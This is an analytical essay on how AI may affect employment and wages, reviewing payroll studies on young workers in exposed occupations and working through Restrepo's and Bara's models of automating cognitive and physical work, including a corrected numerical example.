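The best evidence on whether exposed jobs are going first comes from American payroll data. Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen (2026), in *Canaries in the Coal Mine?*, followed 3.5 to 5 million employees a month until June 2026 and ranked their occupations by exposure, mainly using the index of Eloundou and colleagues. They found no sign of widespread job losses. Since ChatGPT's release in November 2022, employment had grown by about 6% in the whole sample and by about 4% in the most exposed fifth of occupations.

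Employment of workers aged 22 to 25 fell by about 11% in the two most exposed fifths of occupations and rose by about 10% in the other three. Their employment in the exposed jobs was therefore 19% lower than if it had kept pace with the others (0.89/1.10 = 0.81). A year earlier, the gap was 15%. Older workers showed no comparable gap. The gap came mostly from employers hiring fewer young people, and they had not dismissed more of them.

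Erdil's theory does not predict this difference between age groups, because evolution and data abundance are the same for programmers aged 23 and 50. Tacit knowledge explains it better. Brynjolfsson and colleagues found that young people lost ground in occupations that rely on knowledge from textbooks and written procedures, while experienced workers gained in occupations that rely on tacit knowledge. Language models are trained on textbooks but lack what a worker learns from 20 years of dealing with a firm's customers. The employment data therefore give most support to tacit knowledge, the factor in Schaal's index that runs against the other three.

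It is less clear how much of the gap AI caused. Among young workers, employment growth was about 18 percentage points lower in the most exposed fifth of occupations than in the least exposed fifth. When the researchers adjusted for the share of workers in each occupation with degrees, the difference fell to about 9 points, and its confidence interval included zero. Something other than AI may have hurt graduates' jobs. AI may also be best at what universities teach, in which case adjusting for education removes part of AI's effect. Employment in the more and less exposed occupations had also followed somewhat different trends before ChatGPT, and the gap is smaller in national surveys.

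In October 2026, Bergeaud, Bertheau and other researchers in France reported a similar pattern in *Generative AI*. Permanent hires of young people had fallen more in occupations exposed to AI, although firms that used AI intensively employed about as many people in total as other firms.

Fairlie and Wu (2026), in *The Early Impacts of AI on Employment among Recent College Graduates*, looked at unemployment instead and found no significant rise among recent American graduates in the summer of 2026. This is compatible with the American payroll data, in which growth in less exposed jobs made up for most of the losses and total employment at ages 22 to 25 fell by only 2%. A graduate who wanted to be a programmer but now manages a shop doesn't count as unemployed. Irwin and Brown (2026), in *1m+ missing jobs*, likewise suggested that AI may be slowing hiring more than it is raising unemployment.

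The evidence on pay is contradictory. Brynjolfsson and colleagues saw the adjustment in employment, not in base pay. In *The Impact of AI on the U.S. Labor Market*, a paper from the asset manager Apollo, Edlich and Slok (2026) found slower real wage growth in the occupations where people use Claude most, and no detectable effect on employment. They compared whole occupations, so they could easily have missed a fall in employment among the young, who make up less than a tenth of the payroll sample. That doesn't explain the difference in wages. They also found the largest effects among the lowest earners and none among the highest, the opposite of what Schaal's index would suggest.

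Any effect on the economy as a whole is still hard to find. In October 2026, the Budget Lab at Yale found no clear link between AI use and employment, according to EconoTimes' *Economists Test AI as Effects on Research Jobs Remain Unclear* (2026). PBS News reported in *What to know about a better-than-expected jobs report amid AI bubble concerns* (2026) that American employers added 165,000 jobs that month.

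These figures can't confirm Erdil's order. They show office work under more pressure than manual work, as his order predicts, but an index based only on what language models can do predicts the same. Schaal has published the scores for each factor, so economists could repeat the payroll comparison with performance variance alone. If variance still predicted where young people fared worse when comparing occupations with similar amounts of data, that would be much better evidence for the theory.

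### How much is research worth?

The jobs that AI automates first may not be the ones that matter most to the economy. Erdil and Barnett argued in their podcast that automating mathematics alone would add little. Mathematicians earn a tiny share of all wages, and even if every new technology depends on mathematics, developing one has perhaps hundreds of other bottlenecks. Erdil and Barnett expected most of AI's value to come from ordinary work, such as extracting resources, manufacturing, organising people and routine maintenance.

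Output per hour of work in the United States grew by about 1.9% a year from 1988 to 2022. Epoch AI's *Most AI value will come from broad automation, not from R&D* attributes about 0.4 percentage points of that, or a fifth, to spending on research and development. About half of the growth came from giving workers more equipment and buildings, and the rest came from sources such as better management and learning on the job. The paper also estimates that 10% more labour would raise output by about 6%, roughly five times as much as 10% more research would.

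A common reply is that research is worth far more than anyone pays for it, because most of the benefit goes to people other than the inventor. Erdil and Barnett's figures partly support this. They say the country spends about 20 times as much on labour in general as on research labour. If 10% more labour in general raises output five times as much as 10% more research labour, but costs 20 times as much, then a dollar of research adds about four times as much output as a dollar of ordinary work.

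Both sides can therefore be right, because research can be worth several times what it costs and still add less in total than ordinary work, which there is far more of. If only a few AI workers were available, society would gain most by using them for research, but ordinary work would matter more once there were enough to do most jobs.

Erdil and Barnett gave two answers to the reply. The first is that even if research caused all the productivity growth that extra equipment and labour do not explain, 10% more research would raise output by only about 3%, half as much as 10% more labour. The second is that AI companies will use their chips where they can earn money, and they cannot earn money from benefits that go to everyone else. The second answer is a good prediction of what companies will do, but it does not show that research is worth less, since governments could pay for it, as they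 already do. Output is also an incomplete measure, because a cure for cancer would be worth far more to patients than it added to GDP.

Erdil's 2024 list put research among the first things AI would automate, but the essay he wrote with Barnett a few months later expected AI to take over a large share of ordinary jobs before it could fully replace researchers. The apparent contradiction arises because the list was about the abstract parts of research, while the essay is about the whole job. Erdil and Barnett judged that only six of O*NET's 14 tasks for medical scientists could be done with abstract reasoning alone, and only one of those six was among the five most important tasks. The most important task was following safety procedures when handling toxic materials.

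### When one task holds up the rest

An exposure index hides this problem because it averages over tasks. Suppose a job has ten equally weighted tasks, nine that score 2 and one that scores 0. The average is 1.8 out of 2, so the job looks almost fully automatable. But if nothing gets finished without the tenth task, the employer still needs a person, and that person's time may become more valuable. The tenth is a bottleneck task, which limits total output no matter how much of the other work people and machines do.

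Restrepo (2025), an economist at Yale, applied a looser version of the idea to the whole economy in *We Won't be Missed*. He calls work a bottleneck if the economy cannot keep growing unless the amount of that work keeps increasing or its value rises without limit. He suggests that bottlenecks might include producing energy, growing food, delivering goods and advancing science. He calls other work supplementary, and suggests that this might include the arts, hospitality, customer support and academic economics.

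In his model, people or computers can do any piece of work. The amount of a given type is

*X* = *L* + *Q*/α

where *L* is the human labour spent on it, *Q* is the computing power spent on it, and α is the computing power needed to replace one unit of labour. Restrepo assumes that α eventually becomes finite for every type of work and that total computing power grows forever.

Computers therefore end up doing every kind of bottleneck work. If they did only some of it, their output of that part would keep growing while people's output of the rest stayed fixed. An extra unit of the human part would eventually become valuable enough to justify spending computing power on it, however large α was.

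People can still earn wages once AI can do all this work, because their labour saves computing power that has other uses. If replacing an hour of a nurse's work takes computing power that could produce $50 of output elsewhere, the nurse earns $50 an hour. The wage does not rise as more chips come into use, but total output does, so labour's share of income shrinks. That share is at most *H*/(*Q* + *H*), where *H* is the computing power needed to replace everyone and *Q* is the economy's total computing power. If *Q* were 99 times *H*, workers would get at most 1% of income. Restrepo nevertheless expects average wages to be higher than they were before AI could do all this work.

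Some supplementary work may stay with people permanently. In Fortune's (2026) summary of this part of the argument, most jobs are not important enough to be worth automating. A potter, for example, may keep working because the chips needed to automate pottery are worth more elsewhere. This differs from the reason suggested by Moravec's paradox, which is that a plumber may keep working because plumbing is hard for machines.

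### If machines could never do physical work

Bara (2025), in *Moravec's Paradox and Restrepo's Model*, divides the economy into cognitive and physical work. Restrepo had already allowed some tasks to need more computing power to automate than others, although Bara presents the division as dropping an assumption that all tasks need the same amount. Bara's main change is to let α, the computing power needed to replace human labour, be infinite for some essential physical work, so that no amount of computing power can replace the people who do it.

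Bara assumes that output depends on cognitive work *C* and physical work *P* through the formula

*Y* = *A* × *C*<sup>1−β</sup> × *P*<sup>β</sup>

where *A* is productivity and β, between 0 and 1, is the weight of physical work. Under this formula, 1% more physical work raises output by about β%. Once computers do all the cognitive work, everyone who works does physical work, so *P* equals the number of workers, *L*. If competition makes employers pay each worker what one more worker would add, the wage is β*Y*/*L*. Multiplying by *L* gives a total wage bill of β*Y*, so labour's share settles at β. If β is a half, workers receive half of all income forever, and wages grow as fast as output.

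A fixed amount of physical work slows growth in this model but doesn't stop it. If β is a half, 100 times as much cognitive work with the same amount of physical work would give ten times the output.

The share stays constant because the formula, which economists call Cobb–Douglas, fixes each input's share in advance. If cognitive work were a poorer substitute for physical work than the formula assumes, labour's share would rise towards 100% as computing power grew, and if it were a better one, the share would fall towards zero. Nobody knows which is closer to the truth for an economy with that much AI.

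An infinite cost is also hard to defend. People do physical work with a brain that Erdil estimates performs about 10<sup>15</sup> FLOP/s, and robots can already do some household chores, though unreliably. Bara also works through an example with a very high cost, which is more plausible.

### Correcting the example

In the example, β is a half. Replacing an hour of human work takes 10<sup>14</sup> FLOP if the work is cognitive and 10<sup>21</sup> if it is physical. People supply a billion hours a year, so replacing them all takes 10<sup>23</sup> FLOP a year for cognitive work and 10<sup>30</sup> for physical work. Computing power starts at 10<sup>22</sup> FLOP a year and grows by about 22% annually. It reaches the level needed for cognitive work after 11.5 years and the level needed for physical work after 92.1 years.

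The starting figure is wrong. Bara gives the world's AI computing capacity in 2025 as about 10<sup>22</sup> FLOPS, which is a rate per second, but then enters it as the total for a year. A year has about 31.5 million seconds, so the total should be about 3.15 × 10<sup>29</sup> operations. That is three million times the threshold for cognitive work, so computers could take over all of that work immediately. It is also almost a third of the threshold for physical work, which computing power would reach in ln(3.17)/0.2, or 5.8 years.

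Neither version is a forecast, because other inputs are also unrealistic. A billion hours a year is the work of only about 500,000 full-time employees. With 3 billion workers, each threshold would be 6,000 times higher. Growth of 22% a year is far below the 2.5-fold growth that Epoch AI found in the computing power of new chips. The computation assumed for cognitive work also looks much too low. Bara allows 10<sup>14</sup> FLOP for a whole hour, but a brain at 10<sup>15</sup> FLOP/s would use that in a tenth of a second. The table changes these inputs one after another.

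| Version of the example | Years to the cognitive threshold | Years to the physical threshold |
|---|---|---|
| As published | 11.5 | 92.1 |
| With the yearly total corrected | 0 | 5.8 |
| Also with 3 billion workers | 0 | 49 |
| Also with 2.5-fold growth a year | 0 | 11 |
| Also with cognitive work at 10<sup>15</sup> FLOP/s | 5 | 11 |

The estimated gap between automating cognitive work and automating physical work ranges from about 6 to 81 years, depending on how much more computing power physical work needs and how fast computing power grows. So even if Moravec's paradox is true, we can infer little from it about how long manual workers would keep an advantage. The calculation assumes that the necessary software and robots already exist.

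Bara's table has labour's share falling to zero by year 100, which is too early even with the published inputs. At the physical threshold, it becomes worthwhile for machines to start doing physical work, but people would still do plenty of it. By year 100, computing power is 4.85 times the threshold, and Restrepo's formula gives labour a share of 1/(1 + 4.85), or 17%.

If workers can switch freely between the two kinds of work, the model goes through three stages.

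| Stage | Output | Wages | Labour's share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Computers take over cognitive work | Doubles | Flat | Falls from 100% to 50% |
| Only people do physical work | Grows with the square root of computing power | Grow at the same rate | Stays at 50% |
| Machines do physical work too | Grows steadily with computing power | Flat, at a higher level | Falls from 50% towards zero |

Wages never fall in this model, even though labour's share eventually falls almost to zero. How far they rise depends on the second stage, and therefore on how much harder physical work is to automate than cognitive work. With Bara's compute requirements, which differ by a factor of 10 million between the two, wages would end up about 3,000 times as high as they began. If cognitive work instead required 10<sup>15</sup> FLOP/s, they would end up about 17 times as high.

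The assumption that people can switch jobs freely matters most in the first stage. Output doubles in that stage but wages stay flat, because office workers keep moving into physical jobs and this holds down pay there. If 50-year-old translators cannot become plumbers, plumbers' pay would rise sooner and translators' pay would fall towards the cost of computer translation. Young people can switch more easily because many have not yet settled into an occupation. In the payroll data, employment at ages 22 to 25 fell in exposed occupations and grew in the others, which is consistent with some of them switching.
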